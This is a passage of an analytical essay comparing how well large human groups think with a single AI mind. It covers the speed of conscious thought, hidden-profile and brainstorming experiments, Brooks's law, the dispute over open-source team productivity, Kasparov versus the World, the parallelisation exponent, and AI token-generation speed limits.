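Other researchers dispute how far the 10-bit limit extends. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski say it leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the nervous system. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that for conscious tasks he found the argument "pretty airtight". *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that the rate rises with task difficulty when people follow a moving target, so it may not be constant. *The Capacity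 of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimated only 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental process that selects what to attend to. The exact number is uncertain, but for deliberate thought and speech these estimates all fall between a few bits and a few dozen bits per second.

### Is speech really the bottleneck?

These measurements are a problem for the argument from bandwidth. If people form conscious thoughts at about 10 bits per second, speech can keep up with them, and a wider channel would carry nothing more. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate through an implant from Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can already handle.

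Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that every measurement so far comes from people acting through their bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in the results. He doubts it would be orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace. He expects brain implants to bring real gains at first, especially for people who can't speak or move, and smaller gains later.

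Even if Zheng and Meister are right, speech is slow relative to the amount people have already learned. Someone who takes in 10 bits per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, acquires about 90 megabytes in ten years. Reciting that at 13 bits per second would take more than seven working years. Nobody remembers or needs all of it, but the time required explains why two specialists can easily discuss today's problem but can't give each other their expertise.

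Speech is also slow compared with the output of a group, because people can follow only one conversation at a time. If a thousand people each produce 10 bits per second, each person can take in about a thousandth of the total. The rest reaches them later, in summary, or not at all.

### How a few words can carry a lot

People can convey a lot at a low bit rate when they share background knowledge. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one item from a list of about a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If two people know the same list, one can point to any item on it in a couple of seconds, and the other can draw on everything they already know about that item. An engineer can mention "Amdahl's law" to another engineer and both will have the formula and its consequences in mind, while a colleague who has never heard of it needs a page of explanation.

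Xie and Alanwar compare language to a codebook, a table of codes that sender and receiver both hold. A word points to an entry in the table, and the listener already knows what that entry means. People who work together also add entries to the table. In one experiment, pairs repeatedly described abstract figures to each other, and a sentence about a skater with both arms out in front shrank to "the ice skater".

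This makes bits per second a poor measure of how well a group thinks. A surgical team that has worked together for years may need only a few words during an operation. But this shorthand depends on what the listener already knows. In similar experiments with drawings, people from outside the pair could not read the marks the partners ended up using. A new idea takes longer to explain because listeners don't know it yet. Research produces many such ideas, so it probably benefits less from shared knowledge than routine work does.

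Mathematics takes this shorthand furthest, and it avoids much of the trouble with private meanings because a definition states exactly what a term covers. If each definition uses two terms from the level below, a term ten levels up stands for 2¹⁰, or 1,024, basic terms but takes no longer to write. Xie and Alanwar report that in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, the length of definitions written out in full grows exponentially with their depth, while the length people write stays about the same. The reader still has to learn the levels in order, which can take years.

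Computer code goes further in one respect, because people can run a program without understanding it. A statistician can add a new method to a software package, and thousands of biologists can use it the same afternoon. But the code alone may not show them when the method doesn't suit their data.

Writing lets one explanation reach any number of readers, who can check it whenever and as often as they like, but it leaves a lot out. A research paper usually presents the approach that worked and omits the failed experiments, even though knowing about them might save another laboratory months. Xie and Alanwar describe a package for AI agents that tries to fix this by including the abandoned lines of work, raw evidence and runnable code. On two sets of research tasks, replacing the papers with such packages raised the accuracy of answers to questions from 72.4% to 93.7%. On one of the sets, successful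 reproductions rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. People could use the same packages, but they would need time to read them.

### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

The losses described so far come from the channel, but experiments on group decisions show another loss that occurs even when members have plenty of time to talk. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students meet in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, which other students had rated beforehand as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had the most facts rated good.

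In some groups everyone read all the facts. In others the researchers split the facts so that the group as a whole still had all of them, but each member saw a misleading selection. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In one version, the facts looked like this:

| Candidate | All the facts | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad |
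| B | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad |

Each member had a different two of A's good points, so they only had to tell one another what they had read. The instructions even included a warning that the others might have different information.

When everyone had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when the facts were split. In the version shown in the table, discussion made matters worse by raising members' support for B from 61% to 75% and lowering their support for A from 25% to 20%.

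Students who read all the facts by themselves preferred A 67% of the time before any discussion. One person with all the facts therefore did far better than four people who had the same facts divided among them. This is the most relevant comparison between a single mind and a group.

Part of the explanation is probability. In a group of four, if each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that everyone knows has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. Stasser and Titus add that people mostly recall and mention points in favour of the candidate they already prefer.

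Later work confirms the effect. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the facts that everyone had than of the facts that only one member had, and the difference was very large, at two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had full information. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) studied three-person groups choosing between two professors and found that decision quality depended only on how many of the unshared facts came up.

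These experiments show how badly pooling can go, but not how often it does, because the researchers arranged the facts so that every member would start with the wrong impression. If the facts had been distributed at random, most members would probably have leaned towards A from the start, and the group could have chosen correctly without much pooling. A real group is in danger when only one or two people have the important evidence, such as when a single engineer has seen a fault.

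Several remedies help to some extent. In a detective task, *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, found that groups containing people who knew one another were the most likely to identify the culprit when members held different clues, while groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, appointing someone to argue against the favoured option improved decisions but also caused more ill feeling, which could make a decision harder to carry out. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* also lists disagreement among members and trying to recall facts before the meeting as aids. The evidence on disagreement is mixed. When Stasser and Titus tested groups whose members were split between B and C, those groups chose A no more often. However, all seven of their groups that found A despite having the facts divided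 among members included at least two people who preferred A to begin with.

A shared document is a more direct remedy. If everyone writes down what they know and reads what the others wrote before the meeting, every member has all the facts, as in the groups that chose correctly 83% of the time. This is practical for four people with 16 facts per candidate. But if 100 people each write 1,000 words a day, reading everything takes each of them about seven hours a day. Large groups therefore have to choose who reads what, and a fact can again fail to reach the person who needs it.

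Documents also can't make people change their minds. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, which combines nine studies, examines how people's first preferences affect their decisions in hidden profiles. Someone who judges new facts by whether they fit a first preference may choose wrongly even after hearing all of them. More bandwidth between group members would not fix this, and a single mind could have the same fault.

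### Waiting for a turn to speak

Groups that brainstorm aloud usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, even after researchers pool the separate lists and remove duplicates. This loss doesn't depend on who knows what. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found the loss in 18 of 22 earlier experiments and tried to explain it.

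Group members might make less effort because nobody can tell who contributed what, or they might fear criticism. In Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, these causes accounted for only a small part of the gap. They then tested whether the gap arose because only one person can talk at a time, which they called production blocking. Participants sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas into a microphone. In some conditions, lights showed when another member was speaking, and participants had to wait until that person finished. Those who had to wait produced at most about half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked. This was true even when they couldn't hear one another, so distraction by other people's ideas can't have been the main cause. A person waiting to speak has to remember one idea, which leaves less attention for thinking of the next.

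People can easily avoid most of the blocking by writing their ideas down at the same time, in separate notes or a shared file, and reading one another's afterwards, so that nobody has to wait. Typing does not solve the hidden-profile problem, however. Lu and colleagues found that groups pooled unshared facts no better when they communicated through computers than when they met in person. Many tasks, unlike brainstorming, also can't be done in parallel. In a negotiation or a joint proof, each remark responds to the last, so people have to take turns whatever tools they use.

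### Skills that people can't put into words

People can't describe some of what they know, called tacit knowledge, so they can't share it through speech or writing. Jiang uses physical skills to explain why it is hard to transfer. Someone learning to ride a bicycle repeatedly loses balance, feels it and corrects it, until eyes, muscles and bicycle work together. Even an exact copy of one pianist's brain activity would not let another person play, because it would have to suit that person's hands, senses and habits. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day transfer purely factual knowledge.

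Science also depends on such skills. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and every laboratory that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built a working one. The instructions left out details that the writers had not realised were important.

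Apprenticeship is the usual remedy, but it is slow because an expert can watch only a few learners at a time. Video helps with visible movements. Often the best solution is to build the skill into a product. A laboratory that buys a finished laser doesn't need to know how to make one, although it still depends on the manufacturer when the laser breaks or when an experiment needs a different kind.

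### Everyone has to go to school

Each person also has to learn the ordinary, teachable part of human knowledge separately. According to Xie and Alanwar, a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words and has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words of language. A thousand researchers who each spend 20 years growing up and studying use 20,000 person-years, much of it on the same arithmetic, grammar and basic science. If they then work for 40 years, they spend one year preparing for every two years of work.

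Good teaching materials greatly reduce the work of learning ideas from other people. Students now learn in a term what took the inventors of calculus decades to develop. But each student still has to do the reading and the exercises. Reading a 100,000-word textbook takes about seven hours at normal speed, so a thousand readers need 7,000 hours in total, however cheap the copies are.

Copying, one of the advantages on Sotala's list, makes the largest difference here. Training a large language model takes between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as a person hears and reads by age 20, but its developer needs to train it only once before copying it.

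This repeated schooling is not all waste, because it gives people the common knowledge that lets them communicate in a few words. A group could save years by having each member study only one narrow subject, but its members would then have little shared knowledge to refer to. Each fact relevant to a decision would usually be known to only one member, as in the hidden-profile experiments. If they all studied everything, they would understand one another easily but have fewer years left for new work. Most professions compromise, with a broad general education followed by a specialism. A single mind that can hold several specialisms does not face this choice.

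## What is lost in large groups and organisations

A conversation between two people already loses some of what each of them knows, and a large organisation depends on many such conversations. In a group of n people where anyone may need to talk to anyone else, the number of possible channels is

n(n − 1)/2

because each person has n − 1 colleagues and every channel serves two people. Five people have 10 channels, 50 people have 1,225, and 1,000 people have 499,500.

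Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, drew attention to the number of pairs of people who may need to communicate in a team in his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Suppose everyone on a team of n people works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that talking with each colleague. The team then has n(40 − (n − 1)/2) hours a week left for other work. This is 385 hours for 11 people and reaches its maximum of 820 at about 41 people, who spend half their time talking. It falls to 610 hours with 61 people and to zero with 81.

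The book is best known for Brooks's law, "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New people add communication channels, and they also need training. Suppose five programmers have five weeks of work left, and their manager adds five newcomers whose training takes four weeks and half of the original programmers' time. After four weeks the team has done 10 of the remaining 25 person-weeks. Even if all ten people then work at full speed, they need another week and a half, so they finish half a week later than the original five would have alone. If the project had had 20 weeks to run, adding the same newcomers would have shortened that to 13. The law therefore holds mainly near the end of a project, and Brooks introduced it as an outrageous oversimplification. A new copy of an AI system would arrive with its general training complete, but it would still have to learn the state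 of the project.

### Hierarchies and modules

Few organisations let everyone talk to everyone. A hierarchy in which each manager has ten subordinates might have 1,000 workers, 100 supervisors, ten department heads and a director. These 1,111 people have 1,110 lines of reporting, whereas they would have more than 600,000 channels if everyone could talk to everyone. Having fewer channels means that messages can take longer to arrive. A question from a worker in one department to a worker in another takes six steps, up to the director and down again. If each step takes a day, the answer comes back after 12 days.

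Summarising reports at each level of an organisation also loses detail. Suppose each worker writes one page a week, each supervisor condenses ten workers' pages into one, and each department head condenses ten supervisors' pages into one. The director then reads ten pages instead of a thousand. A line on a worker's page reaches the director only if both the supervisor and the department head think it worth keeping, and neither has seen what the other departments wrote.

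The economist Roy Radner analysed the delay in 1993 by treating managers as simple processors, each of whom reads one figure per unit of time and adds it to a running total. If P managers share N figures equally, the total is ready after

N/P + log₂ P

units of time, with the logarithm rounded up. The first term is the time each manager spends reading, and the second is the number of rounds they need to combine their totals. With 1,000 figures, one manager takes 1,000 units, ten take 104, and 500 take 11. Hiring managers shrinks only the first term, so a firm with more figures to digest ends up with a longer delay however many managers it employs. Faster managers would shrink both terms.

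Luis Garicano, another economist, explained hierarchy in 2000 as a way to reduce how much people have to learn. Workers learn to handle the common problems and pass on the rest, so only a few specialists need to learn the rare ones. If workers pass on a fraction q of their problems, and each question takes a manager h times as long as a worker spends on a problem, one manager can help 1/(hq) workers. If q is 1/10 and h is 1/5, that is 50 workers. When communication takes less time in this model, workers learn less and ask more. The arrangement depends on workers noticing that they need help and describing the problem well. For example, a nurse who mistakes a rare drug reaction for a common rash will not call the specialist.

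Modular design reduces how much people need to ask one another. Designers divide a product into parts and fix the rules by which the parts connect, so that people working on one part can ignore the inside of the others. A hundred programmers in ten teams of ten have 450 channels within their teams. If one member speaks for each team, there are another 45 between teams, for a total of 495, compared with 4,950 if every programmer had a channel to every other. But designers have to choose the division early, and the best improvement may require changes that don't fit it. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) found that established makers of machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon repeatedly lost their lead when a new generation of machines used much the same parts but connected them differently. They attributed this to the firms' departments and habits of communication, which still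 followed the old design.

### Effort, honesty and status

Even with perfect communication, members of a group may not want the same things. If ten people share a reward equally, each receives only a tenth of the value of an extra hour's work. More than a century ago, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulled less hard on a rope, on average, as their group grew. Poor timing could explain part of this, but people also make less effort when they think others are helping. In a 1974 experiment by Alan Ingham and colleagues, blindfolded people pulled less hard when they believed others were pulling behind them, even though they were pulling alone.

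People also control what they report. A department head who wants a larger budget may exaggerate a problem, and a project leader may hide a delay. More bandwidth would not make these reports more accurate. A single mind would have less of this problem because its parts usually serve one goal, an advantage Sotala lists as co-operation.

Competition for status may waste talent too. Yudkowsky wonders why a ten-person start-up often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. He suggests a "hero theory", in which an organisation has room for one to five people whose work counts as important, and others sense that these places are taken and stop trying for them. He admits that this mechanism isn't very plausible, and offers the alternative that everyone's attention goes to a few leaders. The comparison between start-ups and corporations is also shaky, because people remember the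 successful start-ups.

### Experiments on team size

Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, measured several of these effects together. They recruited online workers for crisis mapping, which means turning reports of a disaster into a map that relief agencies can use. The workers received 1,567 messages that people had posted on Twitter about a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines. They had an hour to find reports of damage, describe and locate each event, and correct one another's entries. There were 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 people. The researchers scored each map against a checked list of 49 events, using a measure that combines precision P (the share of a team's events that were correct) and recall R (the share of the 49 events that it found):

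F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

People in the largest teams made about 30% less effort than people working alone, although their pay depended on their own working time as well as the team's result. They also moved towards easier work. The share of effort they spent describing and locating events fell by about half, while the share spent filtering out irrelevant messages rose by about half.

Larger teams nevertheless produced better maps. Many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate, but the researchers found no size at which extra people made the map worse. To see whether collaboration itself helped, the researchers also merged the maps of people who had worked alone. Up to about eight hours of total labour, the merged maps were generally better than those of real teams, but beyond that they got worse. Teams of 16 or more people scored 0.535 on average, while merged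 maps from 16 or more people scored 0.348.

The merged maps included more of the true events but also kept everyone's mistakes, whereas a real team could settle conflicting reports. The comparison somewhat favours the teams, because a single editor could have removed many of the errors from a merged map. The experiment also had only four teams of each of the two largest sizes. Still, these beginners matched the map that 18 to 32 volunteers made from the same messages in 12 hours during the real disaster. The teams had an hour, which was probably too short for useful specialisation to develop, so the experiment may understate what a practised team can do.

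*Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy* (2021), by Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and colleagues, examined whether the kind of task affects how well groups perform compared with individuals. Participants assigned students to rooms, following rules about who could live near whom. The researchers defined a task's complexity by the number of its components and the dependencies between them, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Knowledge@Wharton reports that groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex problems, but not on simple ones. According to MIT Sloan, Almaatouq advises managers to give a complex problem to a group when they need a workable solution quickly, and to give a simple one to people working independently.

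This goes against the idea that dependencies always favour a single mind. One person has trouble keeping many interacting rules in view, and colleagues can notice when one is broken. However, *Better together?* also used a room assignment task and found the opposite, with groups outperforming individuals on the low-complexity problems. Its participants were learners, and the results may differ because the harder problems left them no attention to spare for coordinating. We can't infer much about groups of a thousand from either result.

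### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and a record of who changed it and when, so researchers can compare teams of very different sizes. Two research groups in Zurich compared them this way and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They counted the active developers, c, in each five-day period and the number of commits, R, which are saved changes to the code. On average they found

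R ∝ c^(4/3)

so doubling the number of active developers multiplied output by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. For the Apache web server the exponent was about 1.5.

Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016) examined 58 projects with more than 50 developers each and found that output per person fell as teams grew. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) reported that commits per active developer fell in proportion to team size to the power −0.24, so doubling the team went with about 15% fewer commits from each active developer. The exponent was −0.75 when they counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, whether or not they were active that week. At that rate, doubling the team raises total output by only about 19%. Scholtes's group linked the decline to the burden of coordination. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams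 using git2net* (2019), they measured this burden by how often developers had to revise one another's code.

Both groups of researchers suggested that their results differed because they had studied different projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this by applying each method to both sets of projects, and found that the choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. It then corrected a bias in each method. The table gives the number of projects in which output per person rose with team size.

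| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's, original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The bias in Sornette's method came from a statistical filter that discarded periods with little relation between team size and output. Scholtes's method included the first months of each project, when a small team often uploads code it wrote earlier and so appears extremely productive. The corrections brought the results closer together, but a large gap remained.

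There are other reasons to doubt that the higher exponent measures the benefit of working together. A busy week before a release may bring in more people and also more work per person. Sornette and colleagues explain that the exponent could also arise without collaboration, because a few contributors write most of the code and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the chance that someone makes more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ, with μ below 1, the total for c contributors grows roughly as c^(1/μ). They also acknowledge that their sample favours projects that survived.

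Team size may explain part of the conflict. In Sornette and colleagues' data, the exponent fell to about 1 or below once more than 30 to 50 developers were active. Gut and Goldman report that the larger collection of projects in Gote's *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022) showed slight gains for teams of fewer than 20 people and losses for bigger ones. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* models this pattern with an exponent that can exceed 1 in small groups and drop below 1 in large ones. But a study of industrial software by Luigi Lavazza and colleagues, which Gut and Goldman also review, mostly found no reliable gain or loss from scale.

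How a team divides its work seems to matter as well. Goran Murić and colleagues counted an "effective" team size, 2^H, where

H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

and fᵢ is the share of the work that member i does. Four people who contribute equally have an effective size of 4. If one does 70% and the others 10% each, it is about 2.6. Among projects with fewer than 20 contributors, those with a smaller effective size were more productive. Brooks had recommended something similar, a "surgical team" in which a few skilled programmers write most of the code and everyone else supports them. If that is the best arrangement, much of a software team's thinking already takes place in a few heads.

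### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky's main example is a chess game between one strong player and a very large group. In 1999 Microsoft invited anyone on the internet to vote on moves against Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a similar crowd in 1996, so the organisers gave this one more help. Four young chess stars recommended moves, a grandmaster wrote a commentary, and participants could discuss the position on a public forum. Each pair of moves took two days, including 18 hours for the vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, about 5,000 of them on a typical move.

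The crowd played far better than its regular members could have alone. On the tenth move Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, found a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and many commentators soon thought the crowd's position was at least as good as Kasparov's. Krush became the crowd's organiser and kept a tree of possible continuations. She updated it with suggestions and refutations from the forum, which saved people from analysing the same lines twice. Even much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, once by a vote of 42.61% to 42.14%.

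After 50 moves each side had a new queen, and later computer analysis proved that the position was drawn. The crowd lost the game on move 54, when it followed Krush and the forum's recommendation to give up a pawn. The other three advisers had proposed moves that would have kept the draw. On move 58 Krush's advice arrived late after an email mix-up, and the weaker of two moves won the vote, though neither could have saved the game by then. Microsoft threw out the next vote because of ballot stuffing. After his 62nd move Kasparov announced a forced checkmate, and 51% of the voters chose to resign. The game had lasted four months, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into one.

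Yudkowsky compares the roughly 10¹⁸ synapses (connections between neurons) in the crowd's 5,000 brains with the 10¹⁴ in Kasparov's. He attributes Kasparov's win partly to the crowd's limited communication. Nobody in the crowd could analyse a position, copy that state of mind to a hundred others to explore variations, and then combine what they found. He concedes that many voters were too weak at chess to contribute much, but says this is also typical of human groups, because they can't copy a skill from their best member to the rest.

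Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's forum, which Kasparov confirmed in an online chat after the game, while the crowd could not see Kasparov's analysis. Yudkowsky thinks this substantially weakens the evidence, and he is right. Kasparov had his own analysis plus much of the crowd's, so the game was not an equal contest between one mind and many. He also consulted two other players at times, and the crowd had help from chess computers. The losing move is weak evidence for the bandwidth argument too, since the voters could see three better recommendations and chose to trust the adviser who had usually been right. But a crowd that large could only discuss its plans in public, where its opponent could read them.

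### The parallelisation exponent

Forecasters often reduce all these losses to one number, the parallelisation exponent λ, where N workers are N^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, fifty workers are fifty times as fast as one, and if λ is 0, they are no faster. At λ = 0.4, a harsh value, they are 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times as fast. By the same rule, it takes k^(1/λ) people to match one equally capable mind that runs k times as fast as a person.

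| λ | Speed of 50 workers | Speed of 1,000 workers | People needed to match a mind 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 16 | 316 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 63 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 251 | 18 |
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 10 |

The choice of λ therefore matters a lot, and the evidence for any particular value is poor. If we treat total commits as a measure of speed, Sornette's average of 4/3 would make a team of 50 developers 184 times as fast as one developer. Scholtes's −0.75 leaves an exponent of 0.25 for the whole team, which would make it 2.7 times as fast.

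The rule also has no ceiling, unlike Amdahl's law. Suppose nine-tenths of a job is divisible. By Amdahl's law, 50 workers do it 8.5 times as fast as one, which fits λ = 0.55. With that exponent, 1,000 workers would be about 43 times as fast as one, but under Amdahl's law they are only 9.9 times as fast. It is therefore risky to apply an exponent measured on teams of 50 to a field of 100,000 people or a million copies of an AI system.

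λ can be low because some steps have to wait for others, people duplicate one another's work, communication takes time or fails, or a growing group has to recruit less able people. What a single mind would gain depends on which of these causes it removes. Suppose the 50 workers are worth only 4.8 partly because poor communication halves their output and duplicated work halves it again. Removing the communication loss would bring them to 9.6, and removing the duplication as well would bring them to 19. The rest of the shortfall comes from steps that have to happen in order. Better connections wouldn't help with those steps, but a faster mind would get through them sooner.

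Duplication is only partly a communication problem. If two laboratories are unknowingly planning the same experiment, they could avoid the duplication by sharing their plans. But when everyone in a field can see the same next step, as with the invention of calculus, most of them would have to work on something less useful to avoid duplication, even if they shared their plans.

### More researchers, similar progress

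Research offers a large-scale test of how much adding people helps. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the pace of progress in several fields with the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In their most striking case, computer chips, maintaining the regular doubling of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. Across the United States economy, they found that progress per researcher had halved about every 13 years.

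The paper's title gives its explanation, that the easier discoveries come first. Yudkowsky had noticed the same pattern seven years earlier, but thought human institutions were the more likely cause. He doubted that ideas were getting harder to find at just the rate needed to cancel the growth in researchers. Such a match could arise at Intel, which might plan its hiring around a steady pace of progress, but a scientific field takes whatever funding it can get.

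An economic model that Jones proposed in 1995 answers this doubt. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers, and suppose technology grows at a rate proportional to L^λ/A^β, where β says how quickly ideas get harder as knowledge accumulates. If L grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually settles at the growth rate

g = λn/β

without anyone coordinating it. If progress runs faster than this, ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows, and it slows down again. The formula also shows why the growth record can't settle the argument. It depends on λ and β only through their ratio, so a field with badly organised researchers and slowly hardening problems can progress at the same steady rate as a well-organised field whose problems harden quickly.

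An outside estimate of λ would help to separate the effect of crowding from that of harder problems. If λ were 0.4, which is a harsh value, an 18-fold rise in chip researchers would multiply effective research effort by only 18^0.4, or 3.2. Crowding would then account for a factor of 5.7 in the decline, and the problems would still have become 3.2 times harder. If λ were 0.8, the problems would have become about ten times harder. Crowding would explain the whole decline only if the extra researchers contributed nothing. Ideas have therefore probably been getting harder to find in this field, and a single AI mind would face the same harder problems.

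Yudkowsky also mentions causes that neither explanation fully covers. If Max Planck was right that new scientific truths win only when the older generation dies, a field has to wait for that generation to leave, however many people it hires. Universities may also know how to train people to publish papers but not how to train great scientists, in which case real research effort has grown less than the number of researchers. If these conjectures are right, an AI system might avoid some of this resistance to new ideas.

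### What large groups achieve

Groups also gain from dividing work, so measuring only their losses can make them look worse than they are. Adam Smith reported in 1776 that ten workers in a pin factory, who divided about eighteen steps among themselves, made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought none of them could have made 20 a day working alone and without training in the trade. Smith credited practice, the time workers saved by not switching between jobs, and machines that suited each step. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that specialisation is usually limited by the cost of coordinating specialists. If so, cheaper communication would let people specialise further, and groups that adopted better tools for it would recover some of their losses.

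Scientists have become more specialised as their teams have grown. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi found in 2007 that teams had increasingly replaced lone authors across nearly all fields, and that papers by teams received more citations. This may be partly because each author tells colleagues about the work. But for much of modern research, there is no individual result to compare with the team's, because nobody could design a passenger jet or run a particle accelerator alone within a lifetime.

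Groups also catch errors that their members miss. If three reviewers each overlook 30% of the mistakes in a design, independently of one another, together they will miss 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they share the same blind spots, they will still miss 30%, and so may one mind that checks its own work three times. Speed and internal bandwidth alone therefore don't give one mind a varied group's ability to catch errors. Free communication can weaken this ability in a group, because people who hear one another's opinions early may all settle on the same mistake.

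Markets coordinate far more people than any hierarchy, and they do it with very little bandwidth. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin, whose price rises if a mine closes or someone finds a new use for it. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin, although hardly any of them know what happened. A price of a few digits is enough because each manufacturer already knows its own business. Maillart and Sornette repeat the standard explanation that firms exist alongside markets because hiring someone permanently can cost less than finding the same skill again and again. Open-source projects fall between firms and markets, since contributors choose their own tasks and review one another's work.

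Prices work less well for new ideas. As the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents help when an inventor can describe and protect an invention, but they do little for a hunch or a record of failed experiments, which researchers usually share only with close colleagues.

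## How fast an AI model can think in sequence

When each step of a task needs the result of the one before, one AI mind can beat a well-organised group only by completing those steps faster. People often estimate how much faster by comparing neurons with computer chips. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while the parts of a chip switch in about a nanosecond, roughly a million times faster. Yudkowsky's estimate of the speedup physics allows is at least as high. But in late 2026 leading language models typically write about 50 to 90 tokens per second, which is only about 14 to 25 times the 3.6 tokens per second of a person giving a talk at 160 words a minute.

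### The hundred-step rule

In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence when it recognises a face or understands a short sentence. People do these things within about a second, and each neural step takes several milliseconds. The brain must therefore do most of its work in parallel, with huge numbers of neurons active at each step.

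To produce one token, a large language model might run through 100 layers in order, each doing about a billion multiplications, most of which don't depend on one another. A chip running at 2 gigahertz goes through 2 billion clock cycles a second, so a model writing 50 tokens per second takes 40 million cycles per token, or 400,000 per layer. Comparing a neuron's firing rate with a chip's clock rate therefore greatly overstates the model's serial speed.

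It makes more sense to compare layers with rounds of neural firing. The model completes 5,000 layers a second and the brain about 100 rounds, so by this count the model is about 50 times as fast. The comparison is still loose, because nobody knows how much thinking happens in a layer compared with a round of firing.

The arithmetic in each layer needs far fewer than 400,000 ticks. A layer mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the products, and adding 16,384 products in pairs takes only 14 rounds, so much faster hardware is possible in principle. Current chips spend most of their time moving data, and they usually serve many customers at once.

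### Reading is much faster than writing

A model reads in parallel but writes one token at a time. The research group Epoch AI measured reading speed by sending long prompts to several models, with reasoning switched off and an instruction to reply only "OK". Its results imply that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 takes about 12 seconds to read 900,000 tokens and start its reply. A person reading 238 words a minute would need 47 hours, about 14,000 times as long. The test doesn't measure how well the model understands the text.

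Some models also read more slowly as prompts get longer, because they have to relate each token to all the earlier ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, from the AI company OpenAI, an extra 10,000 tokens add 0.14 seconds to the wait when the prompt has 100,000 tokens, and 0.32 seconds when it has a million. For Sonnet 5, the extra wait stays at 0.13 seconds.

An AI model can already absorb information far faster than people can, but reading a field's papers in a minute doesn't produce the field's next result. That takes reasoning, and a model reasons only as fast as it writes, which is slower than it reads.

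### The limit set by memory

The weights of a large model don't fit in the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. They sit in separate memory beside it, and the chip has to read them again for every pass. If the memory supplies B bytes per second and each token needs W bytes of weights, then, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one user can receive at most

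tokens per second = B/W

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active weights count towards W. A model with 100 billion active weights at one byte each has to read 100 gigabytes per token. If its chips together read 64 terabytes per second, it can write at most 640 tokens per second. The same formula gives a limit of about 19 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion weights at half a byte each running on a phone, which is close to what current phones achieve.

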